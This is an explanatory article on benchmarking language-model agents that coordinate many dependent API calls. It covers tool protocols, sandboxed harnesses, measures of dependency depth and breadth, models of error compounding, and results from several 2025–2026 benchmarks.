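# Evaluating language-model agents that must coordinate many API calls

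## The task: one agent, many APIs

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop in which it calls tools, reads what they return and decides what to do next. Most of the tools are APIs (application programming interfaces), which let one program request data or an action from another, such as a hotel search, a timetable lookup, a calculation or a payment. Some tasks need only one call, but others need dozens, made in a workable order, with values from early calls used in later ones and several requirements to satisfy at the same time. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt, to measure how well agents handle such tasks.

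An ordinary chatbot only exchanges text with a person. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* that the main difference between a chatbot and an agent is the environment, because an agent acts on an outside system, such as a website or a company's database, which returns data and error messages that shape its next step. An agent can therefore fail in ways a chatbot cannot, such as making a reservation for the wrong night and then closing with a polite, confident message.

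### What the model sees and what it sends

The model has to work out from a short text, the tool description, when each tool is useful and how to call it, without access to the code behind the API. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools, the core of a description has stayed the same since the first version, Model Context Protocol (2024). It consists of a name, a plain-language account of what the tool does, and an input schema, which lists the parameters the tool accepts. The standard example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) is `get_weather`, which has one required parameter, `location`. A tool call consists of a tool name and argument values, here `get_weather` with the location "New York", and the result comes back as text, here 72°F, partly cloudy.

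Travel tools look much the same, with more parameters. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of travel and shopping tasks, gives agents a hotel search that requires a destination, check-in date and check-out date, and optionally takes a star rating and brand. One sample requirement is a three-star hotel with a washing machine. The agent can include the star rating in the call, but there is no parameter for washing machines, so it has to check the results for one.

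MCP reports failed calls in two ways. If the tool does not exist or the request is malformed, the protocol returns an error, which models can seldom fix. If the request is well formed but a value is bad, such as a departure date in the past, the tool returns an ordinary result with an error flag and an explanation, and the model can correct the date and try again. Neither mechanism detects a valid call that was the wrong one to make.

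Results also contain values that later calls need. MCP keeps no session between calls, so a shopping-cart service returns an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3` when it creates a basket, and the model has to copy that identifier into every later call that adds an item.

### The loop

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, write the loop down formally. In slightly simplified form, let $h_t$ be the history after $t$ steps: the user's request, plus every call so far and every result. Given $h_t$, the model picks an action $a_t$. The action is either a tool call $(d_t, u_t)$, meaning tool $d_t$ with arguments $u_t$, or $\text{Finish}(y)$, which ends the run with the answer $y$. A tool call produces

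$$(f_t, s_{t+1}) \leftarrow \text{Exec}(d_t, u_t; s_t),$$

where $f_t$ is the feedback the model gets to read, $s_t$ is the state of the environment before the call and $s_{t+1}$ its state afterwards. The call and its feedback join the history, and the model picks again. The full record of the run is its trajectory:

$$\tau = ((a_0, f_0), \dots, (a_{T-1}, f_{T-1}), \text{Finish}(y)).$$

The number of steps $T$ is not fixed in advance. More importantly, the model has access to $s_t$ only through the feedback. For example, $s_t$ includes whether a hotel still has a free room, but the model can only guess this unless a call returns it. A search leaves the state unchanged, while a booking or a payment changes it for every later call.

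### Harness and sandbox

The model only produces text. Other software, called the harness, has to present the tool descriptions, run the calls, append the results to the history and stop the run at some limit (400 calls per task in DeepPlanning). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together.

How much the harness matters depends on what one measures. In *TRACER*, Kher, DK and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a set of 128 deliberately confusable retail and telecom tools. At any given moment, most were distractors, meaning tools the task did not need. The model picked the right next tool 57.2% of the time when it saw all 128 descriptions, and 61.9% of the time when the researchers' software showed it only five likely candidates at each step. But in runs where each step followed from the model's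 own earlier choices, shorter lists barely changed task success (58.3% against 58.2%), though they cut the text per step by 61%.

A benchmark that compares models has reason to hold the harness fixed. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) ran all 27 of its models with the same harness and tools, which removes one source of difference between their scores. A shared harness may still suit some models better than others.

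Early benchmarks showed that the APIs need to be held fixed as well. *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) kept 16,464 live web APIs from the marketplace RapidAPI after discarding more than two thirds of those first gathered, partly because so many returned errors. Live APIs return different results on different days, and many sequences of calls can fulfil the same instruction, so the researchers decided that they could not write a fixed reference solution for each test. They had ChatGPT judge whether each run had passed instead, and its verdicts agreed with those of human annotators 87.1% of the time.

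The usual remedy is a sandbox, a closed copy of the APIs and their data, so that every agent faces the same conditions. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built a partial one for *API-Bank*, writing their own 73 APIs and hard-coding results recorded at one moment for those that fetch outside information. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests long workflows that begin with a broken API call, runs its tools against a local imitation of the service that always gives the same response to the same call. DeepPlanning keeps real Chinese train, hotel and restaurant data in an offline database.

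Where agents can change the data, each run also needs a fresh copy, since one agent's payment would otherwise lower the balance that the next agent starts from. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of workflows at a payments company, starts every run from its own copy of the database. All this makes the tests somewhat less realistic. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they built their user requests by adding constraints to a skeleton, and that real users may ask for different things.

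### From two calls to a hundred

API-Bank and ToolBench, the dataset from ToolLLM, are now outdated, but they show where the field began. API-Bank's test set had 314 dialogues with 753 calls, about 2.4 per dialogue. The score was the share of individual calls that matched a human annotator's, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 60.24%. It got 63.66% right when the prompt already contained the relevant API descriptions and 37.04% when it first had to search for an API. ToolBench's solutions were longer, averaging four reasoning steps, and some of its instructions drew on two to five related tools.

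In API-Bank, nearly 18% of GPT-4's errors were calls in a format that the scoring program could not read. This happened because GPT-4 sometimes issued several calls at once, against the prompt's instructions. By January 2026, Zhang and colleagues were treating simultaneous calls as a legitimate and efficient way to work.

Xu and colleagues describe a shift since 2023 from the correctness of single calls to the reliability of whole chains. Call counts in recent benchmarks support this. On the travel tasks in DeepPlanning, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning made about 224 calls per task. In *WeaveBench* (2026), where agents switch between graphical programs and a command line, the best run on each task took a median of 76 calls, and 113 of the 114 tasks took more than 20. The reference solutions in BizAgentBench average 111.8 calls, and the agent has to find the tools it needs among 601. Strong models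 still often fail on tasks this long. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5 completed 64.0% of the BizAgentBench tasks with every requirement satisfied, and GPT-6 Sol completed 61.3%.

A long run does not always mean a long task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates the horizon a task requires from the one a run reaches, since repeated failures can turn twenty operations into eighty. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which averaged 191.3 calls where the reference solutions needed 111.8. Most of the extra calls were lookups. A run can also take fewer calls than the nominal length of the task suggests. In APIFlow-Bench, clean passing runs on workflows with a nominal 20 segments took a median of 14 calls.

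Some calls also matter more than others. The main example in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* is a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of the actions changed anything outside the agent. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person.

### A trip for three

A short invented task shows the difficulty. Three people want to spend two nights in another city. They need two rooms in a hotel with a rating of at least 4.5 and free cancellation, they want to arrive before 14:00, and the trains and hotel together may cost at most 3,000 yuan. The agent has search tools for hotels and trains, a detail lookup for hotels, a calculator, and a validator that checks a plan against rules and reports violations. A careful run takes eight calls.

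| | Call | What it needs first | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hotel search | nothing | A: 480 a night, rated 4.6; B: 420, 4.5; C: 390, 4.7 |
| 2 | Outbound train search | nothing | T1: arrives 11:10, 180 per person; T2: arrives 15:30, 120 per person |
| 3 | Return train search | nothing | 150 per person |
| 4 | Details of hotel A | call 1 | free cancellation, 2 rooms |
| 5 | Details of hotel B | call 1 | free cancellation, 1 room |
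| 6 | Details of hotel C | call 1 | no free cancellation |
| 7 | Calculator | prices from calls 1 to 3, and a choice of hotel and train | 2,910 |
| 8 | Validator | the finished plan and its total | no violations |

The three searches do not depend on each other, so an agent can send them together, and the same goes for the three lookups. The calculation has to wait for both groups, because the agent must know which hotel is acceptable to know which price to multiply. The task's dependency depth, the length of the longest chain in which each call waits for the one before it, is therefore four.

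An agent could also finish in six calls instead of eight if it happened to look up hotel A first and stopped there. One that works upwards from the cheapest hotel reaches A last.

The only combination that works is train T1 and hotel A. Train T2 arrives an hour and a half too late, hotel B has only one of the two rooms the party needs, and hotel C lacks free cancellation. The hotel costs 480 × 2 rooms × 2 nights = 1,920 yuan and the trains cost (180 + 150) × 3 people = 990 yuan, for a total of 2,910 yuan.

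The multipliers are easy to get wrong, since part of the bill depends on the number of rooms and nights and the other part on the number of people. In a sample plan from DeepPlanning, also for three people in two rooms, the fares count three times and the room price twice, but the taxis count only once because one car is enough for everybody.

All six pairings of a hotel with an outbound train fit the 3,000-yuan budget, with costs from 2,370 yuan for C with T2 to 2,910 yuan for A with T1. The only correct plan is the most expensive one, so an agent that reads "at most 3,000" as "as cheap as possible" will choose a wrong plan.

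Suppose the agent skips the lookups and chooses from the search results alone. All three hotels meet the rating requirement, and C is the cheapest and best rated, so the agent picks C. With T1, the total is 1,560 + 990 = 2,550 yuan. The plan meets the rating, arrival time and budget requirements, the calculator's sum is correct, no call returns an error, and the run uses three fewer calls than the careful one. The run still fails, because the travellers asked for free cancellation and the search results contain nothing about cancellation.

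A validator that checks the cancellation rule would reject this plan if the agent called it. The agent could then make another mistake by choosing the next cheapest hotel, B. B with T1 costs 2,670 yuan and offers free cancellation, but B has only one room left for three people, and the agent would have to read the lookup to the end to notice this.

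## What tool-interaction depth means

Benchmark makers describe their tasks as long, deep or multi-step, but they mean different things by these terms. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lists inconsistent definitions of a task's horizon, or length, among the reasons research on long tasks is still fragmented. Some benchmarks count calls, some count messages, and some count the links between calls. For the trip for three, these counts range from three to eight.

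### Counting the trip for three

*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) represents the solution to a task as a graph $G = (C, E)$, where $C$ is the set of calls and $E$ contains the pair $(c_i, c_j)$ whenever call $c_j$ depends on the result of call $c_i$. The paper defines dependency depth as the number of calls on the longest path through this graph, and breadth as the size of the largest group of calls in which no call depends on another, directly or indirectly.

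The longest path in the trip runs through calls 1, 4, 7 and 8, so its depth is four. The two train searches and the three lookups form the largest independent group, with five calls. An agent that sends the three searches and then the three lookups runs at most three calls at once. It could also send the hotel search alone and then the five independent calls together. Both plans take four turns.

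| Quantity | What it counts | Trip for three |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | requests to an API | 8 |
| Turns | messages in which the model makes at least one call | 4 at best, 8 with one call per message |
| Dependency depth | calls on the longest chain | 4 |
| Breadth | calls that could run at the same time | 5 |
| Nested calls | calls with an argument taken from an earlier result | 5 |
| Tools offered | tools whose descriptions the model sees | 5 |

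Three rows have the same number, five, by coincidence. The independent calls are calls 2 to 6, the nested calls are calls 4 to 8, and there are five tools because the two train searches use one tool and the three lookups use another.

Depth normally sets the minimum number of turns, because the model has to read one result before it can write the call that uses it. The actual number also depends on how many calls the model puts in each message. *IdeaTrail* (2026), a collection of agent runs on developing scientific ideas, contains 37,361 messages with at least one call. These messages average 3.27 calls each, with a maximum of 13, so the runs have fewer than a third as many turns as calls.

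The word "step" is more confusing because papers count steps differently. The 145 tasks in *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) need 4.92 calls on average but only 3.32 steps, because calls made in parallel share a step. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), a turn can contain many steps. Each step is to look up one number in a table in the prompt and add it to a running total, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 of these in a single turn.

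Depth can be counted in two ways. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) counts the links between functions, so ten functions in a line have depth nine. Others count the calls, as the table above does. The trip has depth three by the first method and four by the second.

### Nesting is narrower than dependency

*NESTFUL* (2024), a benchmark of more than 1,800 nested tasks, gives each call's output a label that later calls can use as an argument. In one example, a `multiply` call takes the result of `rectangle_area`. The model can write the whole sequence in advance, with labels standing in for values it has not seen, so even a deep task may take one turn. Writing the sequence in advance doesn't work when the model has to read a result to decide what to do next.

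The trip has a dependency of that kind. The calculator must wait for the lookups, even though the hotel's price comes from call 1 and the sum uses nothing the lookups return. If we count only nested links, the longest chain has three calls (1, 7 and 8) and the lookups seem optional, which is how the agent that picked hotel C treated them.

A program that draws dependency graphs automatically can miss this link. In *ParaAgent* (2026), a language model judges pairs of tools and sorts them into four kinds:

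- a hard value dependency, where the later tool needs an argument that only the earlier one can supply;
- a hard state dependency, where the later tool needs something that the earlier one creates or changes, as a payment needs a booking;
- a soft dependency, where the tools usually appear in that order but the later one can run from the user's request alone;
- no dependency, which includes two searches that merely share a city or date given by the user.

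To mark a dependency as hard, the judge has to name the exact argument and the field that supplies it. This rule prevents false links between the trip's two train searches, but the link from the lookup to the calculator has no such field.

Depth also doesn't capture a task's breadth or total number of calls. *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) separates parallel from sequential tasks. One of its sequential tasks is to list countries with radio stations, find channels in one country, search Spotify for artists in a channel's genre, and fetch an artist's profile. This task has a depth of four, like the trip, but it has four calls instead of eight and a breadth of one.

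The number of tools offered to an agent does not determine how many calls a task needs or whether those calls depend on one another. Benchmark labels can hide this. In the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool calls, the "Multiple" category offers several tools but requires only one call, while the "Parallel" category requires several independent calls to one tool. Popescu and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B on a function-calling dataset, and it then scored 87.0% on Multiple and 2.5% on Parallel. The public instruction-tuned version scored 92.5% and 87.5%. An average over categories would hide that the gap between the models was much larger on Parallel. None of the BFCL categories they used includes calls that depend on one another, so even a perfect score would not show how well a model handles depth.

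### How errors compound

In the usual argument that long tasks are hard, each call succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened before it, and one failed call ruins the run. A run that needs $N$ calls then succeeds with probability $p^N$.

With $p = 0.98$, the eight calls of the trip all succeed with probability 0.85, but 150 calls all succeed with probability 0.05. A check after every call that catches and repairs 80% of errors before they do any harm would reduce the error rate per call from 2% to 0.4%, raising $p$ to 0.996.

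| Calls needed | Success without a check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| 150 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

Sinha and colleagues turn the formula around to ask how long a task can get before the success rate falls to some level $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For even odds ($s = 0.5$), the limit is about 35 calls at 98% accuracy per call, 69 at 99% and 173 at 99.6%. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the length of task that a model can complete half the time, even though it adds only one percentage point on a test of single calls.

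The formula does not include depth, so eight calls in a single chain and eight calls sent at once both succeed with probability $p^8$. If deeper tasks are harder than wide tasks with the same number of calls, the cause must be something the formula leaves out.

### Where the independence assumption fails

One omission is that errors can lead to more errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a table of words and numbers and asked them, turn after turn, to add the number for a given word to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, Qwen3-32B, the best of the models answering without written reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69.

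The researchers then edited the history that the models saw. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, so length alone also reduces accuracy. Larger models were no less affected by their own past errors, but those errors had little effect on "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. All of these results are from 2025 models.

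Tool calls show a similar pattern. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analysed 22 models on the 108 tasks of the Toolathlon benchmark, with three runs per task. Lee defined a task's canonical tools as those used in more than half of its successful runs. When the same model passed a task in some runs and failed it in others, a call to a non-canonical tool raised the chance that the next call would also be non-canonical by 22.7 percentage points. The base rate was 18.1%. This figure probably overstates how often one error causes another, because a non-canonical call need not be a mistake, and a harmless detour of three calls produces two pairs of consecutive non-canonical calls.

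An agent can also succeed more often than independence predicts if its errors are concentrated in some of its tasks. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its tasks and succeeds on 96% of calls in the other half. Its average per call is still 98%, but it now completes half of its 150-call tasks, compared with one in twenty if its errors were independent.

*APIFlow-Bench* tests this directly, with tasks that exist both as single subtasks and as chains of up to 20. It predicts each chain's pass rate by multiplying the pass rates of the single subtasks. For chains of two, the predicted and actual rates agreed to within 0.1 points. For chains of 20, the predicted rate was 41.4%, but the 19 models passed 74.4%. (Both figures leave out two groups of chains with tasks that no model passed.) The paper makes these predictions separately for each model and each simulated API service, so differences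 between strong and weak models can't explain the gap.

They suggest two explanations for the gap. An agent that handles the early part of a workflow may tend to handle the rest. The grading may also contribute, because it checks only the final subtask and the earlier ones it depends on, so an agent can pass a chain despite errors that would have failed it on a subtask tested alone. The experiment does not separate these two effects. If grading accounts for most of the gap, the result is weak evidence about how agents' errors accumulate.

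The third omission is recovery after a delay. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* includes a small model with illustrative parameters in which a run is clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03, and a contaminated run fails with probability 0.05 or becomes clean again with probability $r$. After 100 steps, about 10% of runs have not failed if $r = 0$, compared with about 60% if $r = 0.25$. The simple formula gives nearly the same answer for $r = 0.25$. A contaminated run recovers before it fails with probability $0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05)$, or 83%, so the fatal error rate is about 0.5% per step, and $0.995^{100}$ is 0.61. In this model, the share of runs that survive depends mostly on how many errors the agent eventually repairs, and much less on whether it repairs them at once.

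Researchers disagree about whether long runs, on balance, fail faster or slower than a constant error rate would predict. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of agent failures, argues that they fail faster because agents rarely notice and undo an early mistake. Part of its evidence is that agents in a travel-planning benchmark meet most individual constraints but seldom all of them in one plan. A constant error rate also produces that pattern, since a plan with 20 independent constraints, each met 90% of the time, meets all of them 12% of the time. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), another survey, takes a position that is easier to defend. It treats independent compounding as "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", a baseline to compare results against. It also expects runs to end up either fine or badly derailed, with no reliable way yet to predict which.

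### Why depth is hard to vary alone

To measure the effect of depth itself, one would keep the number of calls fixed and lengthen the longest chain. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (Anand, Wang and Du, November 2026) did this and found that other properties of the task changed along with the depth.

Each of their tasks has eight operations, which the agent carries out one at a time through a single tool. Each task also has up to eight registers, each holding a number from 0 to 7, which the agent sees at the start. For every operation the agent chooses among two, four or eight options, and the right choice depends on the current value of one register. Each successful operation then changes the value of a register. A wrong choice ends the run, and so does attempting an operation before its prerequisites are complete.

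The researchers arranged $N = 8$ operations in two ways and set the depth $d$, counted in operations, to 1, 2, 4 or 8. The "chains" family has $k = N/d$ separate chains of $d$ operations each. The "barriers" family has $d$ layers of $k$ operations, and every operation in a layer has to wait for the whole layer before it. At depth two, for example, the chains family is four separate pairs, while the barriers family is four operations followed by four more.

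The number of valid orders is easy to work out. Eight operations with no constraints can go in $8!$ = 40,320 orders. A chain of length $d$ permits only one of the $d!$ orders of its own members, and there are $k$ chains. In the barriers family the layers have a fixed order, and each can be shuffled internally in $k!$ ways. So

$$L_{\text{chains}} = \frac{N!}{(d!)^k}, \qquad L_{\text{barriers}} = (k!)^d.$$

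One of the test programs, the random scheduler, always chooses the right option but picks the order of operations at random. Its chance of success is the number of valid orders divided by 40,320.

| Depth | Valid orders, chains | Random scheduler, chains | Valid orders, barriers | Random scheduler, barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,320 | always | 40,320 | always |
| 2 | 2,520 | 1 in 16 | 576 | 1 in 70 |
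| 4 | 70 | 1 in 576 | 16 | 1 in 2,520 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 in 40,320 | 1 | 1 in 40,320 |

At depth two, both families have eight operations and the same longest chain, yet one is more than four times as hard for this program, based on exact probabilities from the formulas. In the simulation, none of the 256 random orders at depth two in the barriers family succeeded, which happens by chance about 2.5% of the time.

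The trip for three also has eight calls and depth four. Call 1 must come before the three lookups, the train searches can go anywhere before the calculator, and the last two calls have fixed positions, which leaves 180 valid orders. A random ordering of the calls would be valid 1 time in 224, compared with 1 in 576 and 1 in 2,520 for the two families at the same depth.

Greater depth also leaves fewer operations to choose from at each step. In the chains family, the average number of operations ready to start falls from 4.02 at depth one to 2.70, 1.67 and finally 1. In the barriers family, it falls from 4.02 to 2.13, 1.33 and 1. This makes the task harder for an agent that ignores prerequisites, but it leaves less to decide for an agent that tracks them, since at depth eight only one operation is ever legal next.

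The other programs in the audit all schedule correctly, so depth by itself hardly affected them. One with perfect memory succeeded on every task. Another could store only two registers. Its score changed by 0.02 points between depth one and depth eight, but fell by about 49 points when the number of active registers rose from one to eight.

That result carries over only partly to API tasks. In the audit, a link between two operations only fixes their order. In the trip, the link from the hotel search to a lookup also passes along a hotel's identifier, which the model can copy wrongly. Maekawa and colleagues tested real models on tasks that do pass values along the links, and the effect of depth was similarly hard to separate from that of branching. GPT-5 did slightly better on pure chains than at somewhat smaller depths, which they attribute to the chains having fewer branches.

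Anand and colleagues acknowledge that their study shows little about language models. Most of it, 393,216 runs in the main experiment, used short programs with weaknesses the researchers had built in, so the failures confirm that the test detects those weaknesses. The results also depend on the rule that one error ends the run. In a follow-up that allowed retries, a program that guessed, remembered its failed guesses and could make up to 56 errors solved every task, but needed 27.87 calls on average instead of eight.

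The language model GPT-6 Luna completed two of three tasks at depth one and three of three at depth eight. In a second test of 16 runs, it did 25 points worse at depth eight than at depth two. With so few runs, neither difference means much. The researchers also ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 256 tasks. It completed none of the tasks and only 21 of their 2,048 operations. In 162 of the 256 runs, the first failure was an operation attempted before its prerequisites were complete.

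## How success changes as tool chains get deeper

Across benchmarks, agents fail more often on long tool tasks than on short ones. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), 24 models solved 39% of the tasks that needed one or two tools, 23% of those that needed three or four, and 13% of those that needed five or more. The cause is less clear, because a longer task usually has a deeper dependency graph but also gives the model more text to read and more chances to make a mistake. Long and short tasks can also differ in kind. In DynamicMCPBench, models solved about 14% of the hardest type of task, which required choosing between servers and combining several steps, and about 40% of the easiest, which only required telling similar tools apart.

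### The same number of calls in a longer chain

Maekawa and colleagues came closest to varying depth alone with real language models. Their program FuncBenchGen invents functions with meaningless names such as `func_yep`, each of which turns one or more input numbers into one output number. The model sees the functions, some starting values and the name of a variable to find. It has to work out the dependency graph from the function descriptions, by noticing that one function produces the type of value that another takes. The program generates its tasks at test time, so no model can have seen them in training.

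A function called with a wrong input returns a random wrong number instead of an error message, so one bad value can spoil everything after it. The researchers capped each run at twice the number of calls it needed.

The generated tasks required 5, 10 or 20 functions, spanned many depths and included up to 40 distractors. Each model completed 200 runs with 5 required functions, 450 with 10 and 500 with 20. All seven models date from 2025.

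| Model | 5 required calls | 10 required calls | 20 required calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5% | 14.4% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 2.2% | 0.2% |

Part of this drop is expected, because longer chains have more calls to get wrong. If GPT-5's error rate per call had stayed constant, its score of 72.5% on five calls would have fallen to 53% on ten and 28% on twenty. The actual scores were 38.2% and 15.0%, so the error rate per call also rose.

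To see whether depth was responsible, the researchers compared tasks that all needed ten calls, so the number of calls can't explain the difference in success. GPT-5 solved nearly 90% of the tasks when nine functions fed directly into the tenth (a depth of two calls), but less than 30% when the longest chain had between five and nine calls.

The number of nested calls did change, though. In the shallow version, nine of the ten calls use only the starting values, so the model can send them all together, while in a ten-call chain, nine calls need an earlier result. Branching changes too. The program adds random extra links between the required functions, so a function in a task of medium depth may need values from several others. *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis* (2026) found that workflows with parallel branches were harder than straight chains.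 This fits GPT-5's slight recovery on the purest chains in FuncBenchGen.

Distractors (irrelevant functions) lowered performance most when they could take a value that a required function had produced, which made them look like a possible next step. Unconnected distractors had no consistent effect, and GPT-5 did better with them than with none. Reasoning also mattered. At its minimal reasoning setting, GPT-5 succeeded on more than 50% of five-call tasks without distractors, but on less than 20% with them.

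Depth, nesting and branching vary together in this experiment, so it shows that the shape of a task matters a great deal, but not how much of the effect comes from the length of the longest chain. The scores are also out of date, since no model tested is newer than GPT-5.

### Losing track of values

Maekawa and colleagues logged every faulty call. GPT-5 made 6,054 of them, but it never named a nonexistent function or gave the wrong number of arguments. In 79.6% of the faulty calls, it used a variable before obtaining its value, and in the other 20.4% it had the variable but supplied a wrong or stale value. These are shares of calls rather than runs, and one run that goes wrong can produce many faulty calls.

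They then tried a simple remedy in which each function returned its own output and a list of every variable value found so far. The list contained nothing new and repeated wrong values that the model had obtained through bad calls. On five-call tasks with connected distractors, GPT-5's success rate rose from 62.5% (50 of 80 runs) to 81.3% (65 of 80). Most other models also improved, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained little or did slightly worse.

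Adding a list of known values helped GPT-5 on these short tasks even though it made the record longer, so the amount of text can't have been what held the model back. GPT-5 seems to have had trouble tracking which values it had and which it still needed. The list helps with both, since it also shows what is missing. A developer could add the same list to real tools with a small wrapper.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (October 2026) tested how a long record affects a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. The tasks were 70 chains of 16 maths problems in which later problems depended on earlier answers, and they involved no APIs.

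| What GPT-6 Astra received | Chains with the right final answer | Input tokens per chain |
|---|---|---|
| The whole chain in one prompt | 65 of 70 | 1,311 |
| One step at a time, with the full history | 67 of 70 | 35,124 |
| One step at a time, with only the values it needed, plus a check | 70 of 70 | 3,217 |

The full history used eleven times as much input as the short version and produced three more failures. That difference is small enough to be chance, and the check may account for some of it. The more striking result, 65 of 70, implies an accuracy of about 99.5% per link, so a dependent chain of 16 steps is not hard in itself for this model. However, the next step in a chain of maths problems is rarely in doubt, and there are no irrelevant functions to call by mistake. In FuncBenchGen, the model has to discover the chain as well as follow it.

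### Chains compared with independent calls

*TRAJECT-Bench* uses real tools from RapidAPI. It keeps 1,228 of them in ten areas, such as travel, finance and music, and has 5,670 queries. The parallel queries need from three to more than ten independent calls. The sequential queries are built on handwritten chains of tools, in which the output of one tool fills an input of the next. A language model wrote specific requests around these chains.

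Each parallel query also has a simple and a hard wording. The simple wording states which tools are needed and with what values. The hard wording only implies them, for example by asking for hotels with a "good record" instead of hotels sorted by review score. Ten models from 2025 attempted the queries, and a language model judged whether each final answer matched the reference.

| Model | Parallel, simple wording | Sequential | Parallel, hard wording |
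|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.1% | 84.8% | 49.8% |
| Claude 4 | 90.5% | 81.3% | 51.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 88.9% | 82.3% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.4% | 67.7% | 38.0% |
| Average of all ten | 84.2% | 74.2% | 41.5% |

Models lost an average of 10 points when the calls depended on one another and 43 points when the user made the request indirectly. The 43-point drop is easier to attribute to the wording, because the direct and indirect versions require the same calls. The parallel and sequential queries differ in their tools and tasks, so some of the 10-point drop may have causes other than dependency.

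The harness also accounts for part of the gap. When Claude 4 could read each result before choosing its next call, and the software fetched a new shortlist of tools at every step, it answered 94.8% of the simple parallel queries and 91.7% of the sequential ones. This narrowed the gap from about nine points to three.

The researchers also plotted how often the models picked exactly the right set of tools as the number of tools grew. Every model declined, most steeply between three tools and five, and the researchers call the step from short to medium length the main bottleneck. That seems too strong, because a constant error rate also produces its largest drop at the start. If a model picks each tool correctly 90% of the time, it gets all of them right in 73% of three-tool tasks, 59% of five-tool tasks and 48% of seven-tool tasks. The plots also include the parallel queries, which are those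 with simple and hard wordings, so dependency depth can't be the cause of the decline. A constant error rate does not explain why o4-mini and Kimi K2 fell sharply after seven tools while Claude 4 and DeepSeek stayed fairly stable.

*Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tests agents with unreliable tools. Accuracy again fell as tasks needed more tools, though the decline was not perfectly steady for every model. The paper attributes the fall to compounding risk.

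### Escape rooms with up to 25 parts

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentEscapeBench*, wanted tasks that agents could not solve from familiarity with travel bookings or customer service, so they generated 270 escape-room puzzles. In each one, the agent inspects tools and objects for clues and must produce one final value that opens the exit. The tools are real functions, including decryption, unzipping a file and finding the shortest path through a network. Some tools appear only after the agent has solved another part of the puzzle.

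The puzzles come in five tiers, with 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 nodes (tools and items) in the dependency graph. Each of the first four tiers has 60 puzzles, and the last has 30. Sixteen models attempted each puzzle once, except that only the three strongest attempted the 25-node tier. For comparison, human participants attempted the puzzles with the same interface and feedback, one person per puzzle.

The last column of the table, calculated from the published figures, shows what each success rate at 20 nodes would have been if the error rate per required call had stayed the same as at 5 nodes. The average puzzle needs at least 9.0 calls in the first tier and 36.6 in the fourth.

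| | 5 nodes | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 20 nodes at a constant error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 98.3% | 95.0% | 85.0% | 81.7% | 80.0% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 80.0% | 71.0% | 60.0% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 60.0% | 13.3% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.7% | 83.3% | 70.0% | 53.3% | 43.3% | 87% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95.0% | 81.7% | 70.0% | 31.7% | not run | 81% |
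| GPT-5 | 56.7% | 48.3% | 40.0% | 20.0% | not run | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 declined slightly less than a constant error rate predicts, so having more calls to get wrong is enough to explain its scores up to 20 nodes. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 declined much more than predicted, so either the individual steps must have become harder for them or one error must have led to others. The predictions are rough, because two or three failures in 60 puzzles give a very uncertain estimate of a model's error rate. But even if GPT-5.4 had failed one more of the smallest puzzles, its predicted success rate would only fall to 81%, still far above the 53.3% it achieved. Humans also did worse than a constant error rate predicts, so each step is probably harder for anyone in the larger puzzles.

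Guo and colleagues attribute the decline to dependency depth, but they define their tiers by the number of nodes, and the longest chain can be much shorter than the node count. In a ten-node example that they print in full, Claude Opus 4.6 used ten tool calls in eight rounds, sending the first three together. The longest chain in that puzzle therefore has at most eight calls. The number of nodes, the number of calls and probably the depth all rise from tier to tier, so the benchmark can't separate their effects.

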